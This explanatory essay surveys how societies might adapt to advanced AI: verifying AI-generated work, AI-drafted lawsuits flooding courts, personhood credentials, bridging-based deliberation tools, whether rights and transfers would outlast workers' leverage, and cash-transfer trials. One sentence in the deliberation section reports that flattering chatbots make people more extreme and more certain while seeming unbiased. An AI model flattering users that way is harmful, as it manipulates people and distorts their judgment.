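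Some residents may not want to sell at any price. In 1993, the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked people near a proposed nuclear waste site in Switzerland whether they would accept it. About 51% said yes. When the question included an offer of yearly compensation, support fell to about 25%. The offer may have turned a civic duty into a commercial transaction, or made the site seem more dangerous. These were survey answers about nuclear waste, not data centres, but they suggest that an agent cannot always find out what people would accept by asking for a price.

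Other residents might accept payment but doubt they would receive it. A developer can promise quiet machines and stable electricity bills, but the neighbours can do little to check either promise until the data centre is running.

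## The case for building tools of trust and collective decision

A data centre's neighbours could bargain better if they could check the developer's promises. Advocates of better tools for trust and collective decision think the whole economy will soon have the same problem. AI can produce far more claims, documents and offers than today's courts, identity papers and public meetings can handle, so societies will need new ways to establish what is true and agree on what to do.

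Weyl, Evans and White give the fullest version of this position in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, a 2026 Noema magazine essay supported by a 23-member coalition. They observe that AI companies work hard on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue goals compatible with human values), but that far less money and thought go into preparing society for those systems. They call this preparation "reverse alignment". It matters even if alignment succeeds, because an AI that honestly helped everyone with a grievance write a lawsuit could still overwhelm the courts.

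Weyl and colleagues expect three failures if societies neglect tools of trust and collective decision. In "productivity without prosperity", firms reorganise work faster than people can retrain, bargain or move, so those people don't share in the gains. In "execution without verification", AI produces text, images and code faster than people can check them. In "capacity without constraint", governments and large organisations become more powerful while the safeguards against them stay the same. Retraining and shared ownership mainly address the first failure, so this position contributes most on the other two. Weyl and White lead teams that build the kind of tools they recommend, and the essay gives few figures on how well the tools work.

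### Why checking becomes the scarce step

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) explain the verification problem by comparing the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. Automation costs fall as computing gets cheaper, but verification costs fall much more slowly because they depend on people's time and experience.

Suppose a consultant needs ten hours to write a safety report and an engineer needs one hour to check it. In an eight-hour day, ten consultants write eight reports, and one engineer can check them all. If AI writes 80 reports a day, the engineer can still check only eight. The firm must hire nine more engineers, leave the other 72 reports unused, or rely on them unchecked.

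Competition pushes firms to use unchecked reports, because skipping the checks saves money immediately, while other people suffer much of the harm if a bridge later fails. Catalini and colleagues therefore want firms to be liable for such harm and governments to fund tools and data for checking. They also fear that AI will leave too few experienced engineers to do the checking, just as it could leave too few senior lawyers.

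Adding a second AI checker may help less than it seems. If two independent checkers each miss 10% of errors, only 1% get past both. But two models trained on similar data may miss the same errors, so up to 10% could get through while a firm using them believes only 1% do.

Catalini and colleagues present a theory, not measurements, and it applies less where a computer can check the answer, as in much of mathematics. Courts are a harder case because they have to check both law and facts.

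### A lawsuit that anyone can write

A woman whose credit report lists a debt she has already paid may find that the credit bureau refuses to correct it and that a lawyer would cost more than she could win. With a chatbot's help, she could write a complaint in an evening and file it in an American federal court for $405.

Many people seem to be using AI to go to court without a lawyer. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For two decades, about 11% involved someone without a lawyer. By the 2025 financial year the share was 16.8%, and the number of such cases had risen from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. The growth was in civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure, where writing the complaint is much of the work. Patent and securities cases barely changed.

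Each case also produces more paperwork. In the second quarter of 2025, cases with an unrepresented party generated 23.3 docket entries (filings, orders and hearings) in their first 180 days, compared with 16.9 before generative AI. Because there were also more cases, total entries per court rose by 158%. Entries also rose by 23% in cases where both sides had lawyers, who use AI too.

The number of judges has hardly grown, because only Congress can add permanent federal judgeships. *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (Kim, 2026) describes Maritza Braswell, a magistrate judge in Colorado, who reads through stacks of documents from people without lawyers. Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal trial judge in Minnesota, has called the surge in such filings "an existential threat to the federal courts", according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding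 Federal Courts*.

The courts are coping so far. Shah and Levy found that cases take as long as before and end in much the same ways. Among those resolved within 180 days, judges dismissed 63%, up from 60%, and 23% settled, up from 20%. Outright wins stayed below 1%, which is unsurprising because unrepresented plaintiffs lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. But because there are so many more cases, settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to over 900. Some of the new plaintiffs therefore got something they could not previously have afforded to ask for. A higher filing fee would keep them out along with the people whose cases are hopeless.

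AI may not explain the whole increase. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points to rising household debt and to the federal government's 2025 retreat from enforcing consumer and civil rights law. Debt is a weak explanation because debtors are usually defendants, and almost all the growth came from plaintiffs. The retreat from enforcement fits better, but the share had already begun to rise in 2024. *The New Pro Se*, a separate study of about 2.8 million filings, also found an increase of similar size that persisted after adjusting for earlier trends.

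Software that detects AI writing cannot reliably show how many court complaints were drafted with AI. Shah and Levy's detector found AI text in 18% of a sample of complaints from early 2026. But Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of a single set of complaints in Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. After calibrating their method on filings with invented citations, the Stanford researchers found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints.

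Invented citations are a problem in themselves. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested eight versions of free ChatGPT on legal drafting. GPT-5.1 got 6.57% of citations wrong, worse than some earlier versions. If the woman's complaint cited 20 cases, at that rate it would have about a three in four chance of containing at least one bad citation.

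Software can do part of this checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in real legal briefs and gave an AI agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 access to legal databases. The agent caught every citation to a non-existent case and 84% of citations that misrepresented what a real case had decided. It caught only 18% of wrong page references, because free databases often lack the official page numbers. Liu and colleagues recommend free public access to all court opinions and automatic screening when people file. Shah and Levy suggest relaxing the rule that stops federal judges from drafting opinions with AI, or creating a lower court that handles the simplest cases mostly with AI.

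To know whether the woman had paid her debt, the judge would still need her bank statement and a reason to believe it is genuine.

### Records of where a file came from

A bank could provide that reason by signing the statement digitally. Its software would compute a short code from the file and sign the code with a secret key. The court's software would compute the code again and use the bank's public key to check the signature. If anyone had changed a single digit, the check would fail.

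Content credentials, an industry standard that Weyl and colleagues recommend, apply the same idea to photos, video and other media. A camera signs a picture when someone takes it, and editing software adds a signed record of each change. But a screenshot can discard the record, and most honest files still have none, so a missing record proves little. Watermarks, patterns hidden in the content itself, can survive some copying. The EU and California require AI companies to label or watermark some AI-generated content, but a forger can run a model that does neither.

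Even a picture with a valid record can mislead, since someone can stage a scene in front of an untampered camera. Weyl and colleagues suggest that people may have to treat photographs more like paintings, and believe them only as far as they trust whoever vouches for them.

### Proving that someone is a person

The woman sues under her own name, so proof that she exists would not help the judge. Such proof is useful when the number of people matters. If a city consults residents online about a data centre, the developer could use AI to pose as 5,000 of them. The usual defence is a puzzle that only people are supposed to be able to solve, but *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites a program that passes one of the most common kinds as easily as a person does.

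Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a digital credential that proves its holder is a real person without revealing which one. It relies on two things AI cannot do, which are to turn up in person and to break modern cryptography. One version would work like this:

1. A resident shows an identity document at a government office, which gives each person only one credential.
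2. The resident's phone creates a secret number, and the office signs it without seeing it.
3. When the resident visits the city's website, the phone proves that it holds a signed secret, without revealing the secret.
4. The phone also combines the secret with the website's name to make a pseudonym.

If the resident tries to open a second account, the phone produces the same pseudonym and the site rejects it. The phone produces a different pseudonym for a newspaper's site, so the newspaper and the city cannot link the resident's accounts on the two sites, even with the government's help.

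Few people have anything like this yet. World, a company that scans people's irises, says it has verified about 18 million people, roughly one in 450 worldwide. EU law requires every member state to offer residents a free digital identity wallet. Porcelli proposes that the wallet show its owner's identity to a single issuer, which would return a limited number of anonymous tokens to use on websites. But the limit on tokens per person will not hold until wallets prevent people from registering with the issuer more than once.

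People can also rent out their credentials, as users of an earlier system called Idena did. At $10 each, 5,000 credentials would cost $50,000. A developer with $5 million at stake could afford that, though it would have to trust 5,000 people to keep quiet. A verified person can still paste in text that AI wrote.

### What Aadhaar shows about identity systems

India's Aadhaar, the largest identity system in the world, covers more than 1.3 billion people. It gives each resident a 12-digit number linked to their fingerprints and irises. Unlike a personhood credential, it identifies people by name.

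In the early 2000s, more than half of Indians had no bank account, partly because many could not easily prove who they were. Aadhaar, India's national digital ID system, made opening an account much cheaper, and the government could pay benefits straight into the account instead of through officials who might keep some of the money. World Bank surveys found that the share of adults with an account rose from 35% in 2011 to 80% in 2017, though a government campaign to open accounts also contributed, and many of the accounts went unused.

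Weyl and colleagues report that people, especially those from low-caste, tribal and migrant families, have been denied food rations and pensions because the system failed to recognise them. The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar measured the effect in the state of Jharkhand, where the government introduced fingerprint checks for subsidised food in randomly chosen areas first. The checks alone did not reduce theft, and people who had not already linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card received about 10% less food by value.

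The same economists had found much better results from an earlier biometric card in Andhra Pradesh, which made payments faster and reduced theft without excluding people. One difference was that officials there kept paying people who had no card. This suggests that people need another way to get help when an identity system's technology fails. If checks failed for only 1% of the people Aadhaar covers, 13 million people would need that alternative.

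Aadhaar also makes it easier for the state to watch people, because the same number appears in many databases and officials could use it to combine a person's tax, benefit and phone records. In 2018, India's Supreme Court let the government require Aadhaar for benefits and tax, but stopped companies from demanding it for bank accounts and phones. Weyl and colleagues conclude that the danger depends on how democratic the government remains.

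A personhood credential would prevent this linking, because each service would see a different pseudonym. It would not help a labourer whose fingerprints are too worn for the scanner to read. If websites, banks and public consultations all required a credential, one failed check could exclude the labourer from all of them.

### Finding statements that divided groups support

Once a city knows that its 1,000 participants are real people, it still has to find out what they agree on. Pol.is, an online tool, asks people to write short statements and vote on each other's. Participants can't reply to statements, which prevents most quarrels. Software then groups people who vote alike and looks for statements with support in every group.

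Suppose a city asks whether AI should decide how many hours of home care each family gets, and participants fall into groups of 800 and 200.

| Statement | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Everyone | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI should set the hours | 95% | 10% | 78% | 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.10 |
| AI may suggest hours if a person hears appeals | 70% | 65% | 69% | 0.70 × 0.65 = 0.46 |

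The first statement wins a simple majority vote, while the second gets a much higher bridging score. Ranking by bridging score protects the smaller group from a plan it hates, but does not help it win anything the larger group opposes.

Taiwan has used the method since the mid-2010s. After protesters occupied its parliament in 2014 over a trade deal with China, volunteer programmers helped create vTaiwan, a public consultation process that used Pol.is. In a dispute over Uber, supporters and opponents agreed on requirements such as insurance, and the government used the results in its new rules. According to its organisers, vTaiwan had covered 26 issues by August 2018, and more than 80% had led to government action. The organisers had mostly chosen questions about technology on which the government wanted advice, so the share might be lower for issues such as pensions or land.

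The social network X uses similar logic in Community Notes, which appear under misleading posts when people who usually disagree rate the note helpful. Weyl and colleagues report that a note roughly halves the resharing of a post.

AI could let many more people take part in public deliberation. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, note that citizens' assemblies usually have only 50 to 200 members, because they need trained staff, venues and pay. AI can translate, moderate and summarise thousands of contributions for little extra cost.

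Experiments with AI assistance are promising. Lisa Argyle and colleagues had 1,574 Americans discuss gun control online and offered some of them AI suggestions for rephrasing their messages more politely. The suggestions improved the conversations without changing people's views on gun policy. In a British study with more than 5,000 participants, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind had an AI write statements meant to win a whole group's support. Participants preferred them to human mediators' statements 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

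Enríquez and colleagues would rather use AI to find agreement among statements people have written than to write the agreement. They warn that AI summaries tend to underrepresent minority views, which could cancel the benefit of a bridging score. Chatbots that flatter people make them more extreme and more certain of their views, and those people consider the chatbots unbiased.

The Japanese political party Team Mirai is built around such tools. Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer, founded it in 2025. The party uses AI to gather citizens' ideas and turn them into policy proposals. It won one seat in the upper house that year and 11 of the 465 seats in the lower house in February 2026. Many voters evidently like the approach, but a small opposition party can pass few of its proposals into law.

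### Whether officials have to listen

Legislators need to understand a proposal before they can act on it. From 1972, the US Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment, which published some 750 studies. When Congress stopped funding it in 1995, the office had about 140 permanent staff and cost about $22 million a year. Weyl and colleagues want legislatures to rebuild this capacity, partly by using AI themselves. Without it, members deciding how an agency may use AI to enforce the law will depend on what the agency and its suppliers tell them. Congress has recovered some of the capacity through a technology team at its audit office, but members can ignore advice from their own experts as easily as they can ignore the public.

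Officials often take the advice that suits them. Joan Font and colleagues traced 571 proposals from 39 local consultations in Spain and found that councils were less likely to carry out those that were expensive or challenged existing policy. In France, 150 citizens chosen by lot made 149 proposals on climate change. President Macron promised to forward nearly all of them "without filter", but the government weakened or dropped many. When the citizens met again in 2021, they rated its response 3.3 out of 10. Better software would not have changed this, because the government already knew what the citizens wanted.

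Some rules make public advice harder for governments to ignore. On Taiwan's official petition site, a ministry must reply to any petition with 5,000 signatures, though it can still refuse the request, and each ministry has staff whose job is to work with the public. A city can instead let residents decide, as Aarau in Switzerland did with a budget of 50,000 francs. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) reports that fairer ways of counting votes there produced more winning projects and represented more voters. However, the budget was small, and governments rarely give residents control over large ones.

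Ireland went further on abortion. An assembly of 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country remove its constitutional ban, and about two thirds of voters agreed in a referendum the next year. The result was binding because the Irish constitution can change only by popular vote. However, the government and parliament had to agree to hold the referendum, and they could have ignored the assembly's report.

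## Would rights and transfers survive if the economy needed less human work?

Irish politicians who ignored the assembly's report would have had to face the voters. People disagree about whether elections would still constrain politicians in an economy that needed little human work. Both sides can accept that workers would lose the power to strike. One side expects governments to restrict rights and cut support once they can raise money and defend themselves without most of their citizens. The other expects elections, courts and public benefits to continue because of law and habit, and because officials and owners would hold one another to the rules.

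In *AI and the Transition Paradox*, Sterri uses history to argue that rights and transfers would erode. Working people won democracy and the welfare state when they could stop production and rulers feared revolution and needed soldiers. As AI replaces workers, they will need new institutions more but have less power to win them.

Trammell and Ho explain how support could persist even if the recipients had no leverage and nobody needed them. If one rich citizen evades tax, the others' taxes pay for the courts that make him pay, and the others keep paying because they would face the same treatment. This enforcement works best against individuals. If five of a hundred rich families refuse to pay, the other 95 can force them, but if 60 refuse together, they may be able to change the law.

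People may need leverage to win rights but not to keep them. Much of the historical evidence is about winning rights, so it may have little bearing on countries that are already democratic.

### Oil money and dictatorship

Oil-funded governments are the closest thing to a real test, because they can pay their bills without taxing their citizens' work. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, controlling for other influences on democracy such as income and religion. Countries that exported more oil were less democratic, and not only in the Middle East. Ross considered three explanations: oil lets rulers keep taxes low and buy support, it pays for internal security forces, and it makes a country richer without the social changes that usually accompany growth.

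But a country might have both oil exports and a dictator for some other reason, such as a weak state that never developed other industries. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) therefore compares each country with its own past, using data going back to 1800. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, eight became less democratic as resource income rose, 19 became more democratic, and 26 showed no clear pattern.

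Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that this was like a drug trial without a control group. Oil countries did become somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other countries changed much more. The long time span also hid a change in who received the money. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry, and by one estimate their share rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

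Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without it became democratic at more than twice the rate of those with it. The estimated size of the effect depends on the year chosen for this change. If it is 1980, about $2,600 more oil income per person goes with a fall of one point on a 100-point democracy scale over five years. If it is 1984, the fall is 4.7 points.

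Other researchers think a few unusual countries produce most of the pattern. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, point out that Latin American oil producers became democratic, as did Mexico and Indonesia. They argue that any curse is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, where oil may have affected which states exist. Suppose ten small sheikhdoms are all autocratic, and the five with oil stay independent while larger neighbours absorb the other five. A list of today's countries will include five autocracies with oil and none of the five without it. Oil will appear to have preserved autocracy, even though all ten were autocratic and oil only helped five of them stay independent. After correcting for this bias, Waldner and Smith, in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, found that oil had a negligible effect on how long autocracies lasted.

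The best evidence on the other side comes from countries whose oil production declined. In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) followed 36 countries from ten years before their output peaked to 20 years after. Before the peak, their democracy scores moved in line with the average for the group. Fifteen years after it, the scores were about nine percentage points higher than that trend would predict. Over the same years, government revenue fell while protests and electoral competition increased, as one would expect if oil money had been holding democracy back. Other events around the same time could explain the change in some of these countries, but probably not in most.

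Oil money has therefore probably helped some dictators since the 1970s, though researchers still disagree about how many and how much. Oil seems to have done less political harm while companies kept the profits than it did once governments received them. A government that took a large share of AI profits to fund a basic income would be in a similar position to the oil states after nationalisation. It might also listen more to the companies it taxed, a risk Dorrell raises in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*. For now, rich democracies are far from that position because they still depend heavily on taxes on pay, which Dorrell puts at 46% of government revenue in Britain.

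Paying taxes may also affect how closely people watch their government. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) describes an experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia. Those who simulated paying tax monitored public officials more afterwards, while those who simulated receiving a windfall did not. If this holds more widely, replacing income tax with a visible consumption tax would damage democracy less than funding the government entirely from AI profits, because people would still see themselves as paying for the government.

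### Norway and the Gulf monarchies

Norway shows that a country can have a great deal of oil and remain democratic. All Norwegian men could vote by 1898 and women by 1913, decades before the first large oil discovery in 1969. Politicians who wanted to spend the oil money had to persuade an established electorate, free press and independent courts.

Before oil, Kuwait's ruler relied on duties paid by merchants, who pressed him into accepting an elected council in 1938. He dissolved it within months. Prospectors found oil the same year, and once exports began in 1946, the ruler no longer needed the merchants' money. Ross cites Jill Crystal's finding that oil made the governments of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to their merchants.

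Norway was also richer than Kuwait before it found oil, and it has always had other industries. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, tried to separate the order of events from such differences. They compared each of 12 oil countries with a weighted mix of countries without oil shocks, such as 60% one country and 40% another. They chose the weights so that the mix matched the oil country's characteristics, including its level of democracy, until oil discoveries peaked. Any later gap in democracy is the estimated effect of oil. On average, democracy ended up 8% lower than in the comparison, but India and Colombia, which were already fairly democratic, showed no significant change. That supports the view that order matters, although neither country depends mainly on oil.

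Studies disagree on whether oil weakens existing democracies. Any harm may be too gradual for a national democracy score to register. Ross reviews seven studies of regions and towns, mostly in democracies, and all seven found that windfalls helped local politicians stay in office. In Brazil, elections continued, but when a town received larger federal transfers, its mayor became more likely to win re-election, candidates for the job were less educated, and auditors found more corruption.

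The Gulf monarchies give more reason for optimism about transfers than about rights. Foreigners do most of the private-sector work, yet citizens receive free health care, cheap energy and well-paid government jobs. But the rulers have reason to fear their citizens. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, the Saudi government announced about $130 billion in new spending on housing, wages and benefits. It also relied on soldiers and police who might refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI systems could replace those forces, Gulf rulers would have less reason to be generous.

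The Gulf's foreign workers show that an economy's need for workers does not by itself secure their rights. Gulf economies would stop without them, but each worker is easy to replace, and the government can deport anyone who strikes. Norway does not show what would happen if a democracy no longer needed its people, because most Norwegians work outside the oil industry and the oil fund covers only about a quarter of the government's budget.

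### Why elites shared power and paid more tax

In the nineteenth century, Britain's elite gave the vote to poorer people who were likely to tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the elite did this to avoid revolution. They could have handed out money instead, but protesters would have expected the payments to stop once the unrest ended. Extending the vote made the promise of future redistribution credible because it let poorer people set taxes themselves in later years.

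In a simplified version of Acemoglu and Robinson's model, an elite can keep power by paying workers only if revolt threatens often enough. Suppose the elite offers workers $1,000 in any year when revolt is a serious threat, and a revolution would be worth $400 a year to workers after the destruction it caused. If threats arise in one year out of ten, the offer averages only $100 a year, so workers prefer revolution and the elite has to give them the vote. If threats arise in six years out of ten, the offer averages $600 a year and the elite can keep power. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, introduced a welfare state instead of sharing power.

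If AI made revolt hopeless in every year, the elite in this model would offer neither money nor the vote. But the model cannot show whether people would lose a right to vote they already had, because Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can take it away. They acknowledge that coups happen, but defend the assumption by arguing that once political parties exist, it is hard to exclude their supporters. Someone who expects voting rights to erode would reply that AI could make it easier.

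The history mostly fits their account of how poorer men got the vote. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, studied European countries between 1820 and 1938. They used revolutionary events in neighbouring countries to measure how threatened each government felt, since a revolt in Paris could alarm ministers in Brussels whatever Belgian workers were doing. Their results are consistent with governments extending the vote in response to such threats. *Conquered or Granted?* (2009), a worldwide study, supports the same explanation for extending the vote to poorer men but not to women, who seem to have gained it mainly because parties were competing for support. A group with little capacity for violence can therefore gain rights where elections already matter, which is encouraging for people who might one day have no leverage from striking because their work isn't needed.

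War gave ordinary people another kind of leverage. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage examined 20 countries over two centuries and concluded that mass mobilisation did more than democracy to produce high taxes on the rich. The top US federal income tax rate rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. Supporters of such increases argued that if the state conscripted poor men, it should also conscript rich men's wealth. Top rates rose much further in countries that mobilised for the First World War than in those that did not, and this comparison let Scheve and Stasavage separate the effect of mobilisation from the general growth of government.

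Conscription also helped people win the vote, but only during wars, according to *The Martial Origins of Democracy* by Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues. They found no link between conscription and other steps towards democracy.

Public social spending in rich countries rose from about 15% of GDP in 1980 to about 21% in the early 2020s, even as mass armies disappeared. This suggests that leverage in war was not essential to redistribution. Ageing accounts for part of the increase, but governments could have cut pensions in response and mostly did not. Over the same period, the top American tax rate fell from 70% to 37%. Losing one kind of leverage seems to have helped the rich keep more of their money without ending support for everyone else. However, workers still had other kinds of leverage, and AI might remove several at once.

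### Why rich countries support people who do not work

Rich democracies spend about 8% of GDP on public pensions and about 2% on people who are disabled or too ill to work. Trammell and Ho see these transfers as a reason not to be fatalistic, because employers and governments need little work from most recipients. How reassuring the transfers are depends on why other people keep paying for them.

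Older people's votes can protect pensions from cuts, but they don't fully explain why governments pay pensions in the first place. About three quarters of Americans over 65 voted in 2024, compared with fewer than half of those under 25. When the Reagan administration proposed cutting early-retirement benefits in 1981, the Senate voted 96 to 0 against the idea. But dictatorships pay pensions too. In a 2004 paper, the economists Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin found that democracies spent about the same share of GDP on pensions as other countries with similar incomes and age structures. Acemoglu, Robinson, Restrepo and Suresh Naidu also found that democracy does not reliably reduce inequality.

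Another explanation is family, since a worker whose mother has a pension does not have to pay her rent. Workers also expect to grow old themselves, and any of them could become disabled. Most pensioners once worked, so younger people tend to think they have earned their support. Surveys across Europe by the sociologist Wim van Oorschot found that people consider the old most deserving of help, followed by the sick and disabled, with the unemployed well behind.

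American disability benefits show how much a work record can matter. Social Security Disability Insurance pays people who worked and paid contributions before they became disabled, whatever their savings. Supplemental Security Income supports disabled and old people with little income, including those who have never worked. It pays less, and a single person with more than $2,000 in countable savings is not eligible. The programme has survived for half a century, but its rules have become harsher because Congress left that limit unchanged from 1989 to 2025, while prices rose by about 160%. That resembles the slow decay Leicht predicts for commitments to people without leverage.

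The reasons for supporting pensioners would not all carry over to an economy with little human work:

| Reason people support non-workers today | If most adults had no work |
|---|---|
| Non-workers vote | Stronger, because they would be the majority, as long as elections decided who governed |
| Workers have relatives who need help | Weaker, if a small group owned most of the capital and its relatives were rich too |
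| Workers expect to need help later | Much weaker, because the owners paying the tax would not expect to need it |
| Recipients worked in the past | Weaker with each generation, as fewer people had ever had a job |

People would therefore have to rely more on their votes to protect rights and transfers, and votes might be enough. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* describes research in which people judge the economy by what happens to friends, neighbours and others like them, so job losses can change the votes of many more people than those who lose their jobs. The essay also lists the Townsend movement among the pressures behind the New Deal. Its members were mostly older Americans, many of them permanently out of work, who campaigned in the 1930s for a pension of $200 a month. They had no work to withhold, although the country still needed their grown children's work. They did not get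 the pension, but they helped push Congress towards Social Security.

### How Alaska's dividend has fared

Since 1982, Alaska has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend, regardless of age, need or past work. The money comes from the returns on a permanent fund, into which the state has put part of its oil revenue since 1977. Supporters of universal payments expect them to be popular because everyone gains. When Alaska asked voters in 1999 whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings on public services, about 83% said no.

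The dividend has been less secure than that vote suggested. Oil prices collapsed in 2014, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for that year's payment, which left each resident with $1,022. A state senator sued, but the Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the legislature has to approve dividends every year like other spending. Since then, the dividend has competed with schools, roads and health care for state money. In 2025 it was $1,000, the same as in 1982, although prices had more than tripled. The old formula would have paid nearly four times as much.

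A different tax system might have protected Alaska's dividend. The state abolished its income tax in 1980, and legislators have been unwilling to bring it back. Cutting the dividend by $1,000 costs a family of four $4,000, whether its income is $30,000 or $500,000. That is a much larger share of the poorer family's income, and the richer family would probably lose more from an income tax than from the cut.

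By contrast, the fund has survived, partly because the state constitution forbids politicians to spend the principal. Only an ordinary law protected the dividend. Its popularity has kept the payments going for more than 40 years but has not maintained their value, so constitutional protection seems to have been more effective than popularity.

Alaska's politicians cut the dividend to pay for services that Alaskans also wanted, not because they had stopped needing Alaskans, and voters who disliked the decision could remove them. A national dividend funded by AI would face similar competition from hospitals and pensions, even in a healthy democracy. Its recipients would have more to lose, because most Alaskan adults have income besides their $1,000 a year, while a national dividend might be some people's only income.

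### What would favour one side

Guyana, which has held competitive elections since 1992, is already a useful case. It began pumping oil in December 2019, and its economy has since grown several times over. Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels* finds that oil has not transformed the country's politics as the resource curse predicts. If an opposition party wins an election in the next decade and takes control of the oil money peacefully, that will be evidence that existing institutions can hold. Governing parties might instead use the money to make themselves impossible to remove, which would be evidence that existing institutions cannot hold, at least in a poor country with a short democratic history.

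As taxes on pay supply less of the government's revenue in rich countries, the figure to watch is support per person without work, relative to average income. Total spending could mislead, because it would rise with the number of people who needed help even if each received less. Benefits for people who have never had a job would be especially informative, because these people have little leverage. If those benefits kept pace with average income for a decade while workers' share of national income fell, the argument that support will erode would be much weaker.

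Gulf governments could provide an early warning. Most of their citizens already contribute little to what the economy sells, so fear of unrest may be a large part of why their governments give them so much. If one of these governments automated much of its policing and then cut citizens' benefits while oil revenue stayed high, fear would look like a better explanation than habit or loyalty. If benefits stayed generous after protest had become nearly impossible, habit or loyalty would have to explain them.

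## Is income enough?

Gulf governments give many of their citizens government jobs, some with little work to do, even though they could just send them money. One possible reason is that a job provides things a payment does not.

Suppose AI replaces a bookkeeper who earns $50,000 a year, and the government promises her $50,000 a year for life. People who think income is enough expect her to be better off, since she has the same money and 40 more free hours a week. Others expect her to miss her routine, her colleagues and the knowledge that somebody needed her work. They disagree among themselves about whether an unpaid role could also provide these things.

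No experiment has tested exactly what happens when people lose their jobs but still have an income. Cash trials give people money without changing their jobs, while job trials give work to people who had none, so any prediction has to combine evidence from both.

### What extra money changes

OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Sam Altman helped to fund, ran a trial in Texas and Illinois. It randomly assigned 1,000 people to receive $1,000 a month for three years from November 2020, with no conditions, and another 2,000 to receive $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40, and their household income averaged about $29,900, so the larger payment raised it by 40%.

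*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that recipients worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than the comparison group, which averaged 30 hours. The share with a job fell by about four percentage points. Recipients used most of the extra time for leisure, and did not spend noticeably more time on childcare, exercise or looking for work. They did not find better jobs, although the money let them be choosier.

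The effects on health were weaker. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that recipients felt much less stress and had more reliable access to food, but only for a short time. They visited hospitals and dentists more, yet neither their own reports nor clinical measurements showed better physical health. Mental health and satisfaction with life improved in the first year, then returned to the level of the comparison group.

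Recipients may have got used to the money. They also knew it would stop, and prices rose by about 18% over the three years, so the money bought less. The trial is good evidence that a temporary $1,000 a month does not make people happier for long, but it is weak evidence about the bookkeeper because most people who wanted to keep their jobs could.

Lottery winners keep their money for good. Swedish lottery studies are the most useful because they link large numbers of players to official records and compare people who had the same chance of winning. David Cesarini and colleagues found in 2017 that winners' earnings fell at once and stayed lower, by about 1% of the prize each year. Someone who won $100,000 earned roughly $1,000 a year less, far less than they would have lost by giving up work. An earlier study by the same group found no effect on how long adult winners lived or how often they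 went to hospital.

Lottery winners became more satisfied with their lives. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed Swedish players 5 to 22 years after the draw and found no sign that the gain faded. The effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were much smaller. A famous American study from 1978 found that winners were no happier than their neighbours, but it included only 22 winners.

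### Finland's trial changed the conditions more than the amount

In 2017 and 2018, Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58 a tax-free €560 a month. *Removing Welfare Traps* (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen, 2022) explains that this replaced unemployment benefits of the same amount. Recipients did not have to look for a job, and they could keep the payment if they found one. Officials selected them at random, and participation was mandatory.

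In the first year of Finland's basic income experiment, recipients worked as much as the comparison group. From November 2017 to October 2018, they worked an average of 78 days, six more than the comparison group, according to *Results of the basic income experiment* (2020) by the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health and Kela, Finland's social insurance agency. But the government had tightened the rules for unemployment benefits at the start of 2018, and this affected the two groups differently, so researchers cannot tell how much of the difference came from the basic income.

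Recipients also reported less depression and loneliness, more satisfaction with life and more trust in other people. If these differences are real, extra money is unlikely to be the main cause, because people without work received about the same amount as before. They may have felt better because nobody could take the payment away for missing an appointment. But some recipients still faced conditions. According to Kela's *Basic income experiment* (2020), people entitled to more than €560 in benefits had to register as jobseekers to claim the difference.

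The survey evidence for these results is weak. Interviewers called people shortly before the trial ended, and 31% of recipients answered, compared with 20% of the comparison group. If contented or grateful recipients were more willing to talk, the results would overstate the payment's benefits.

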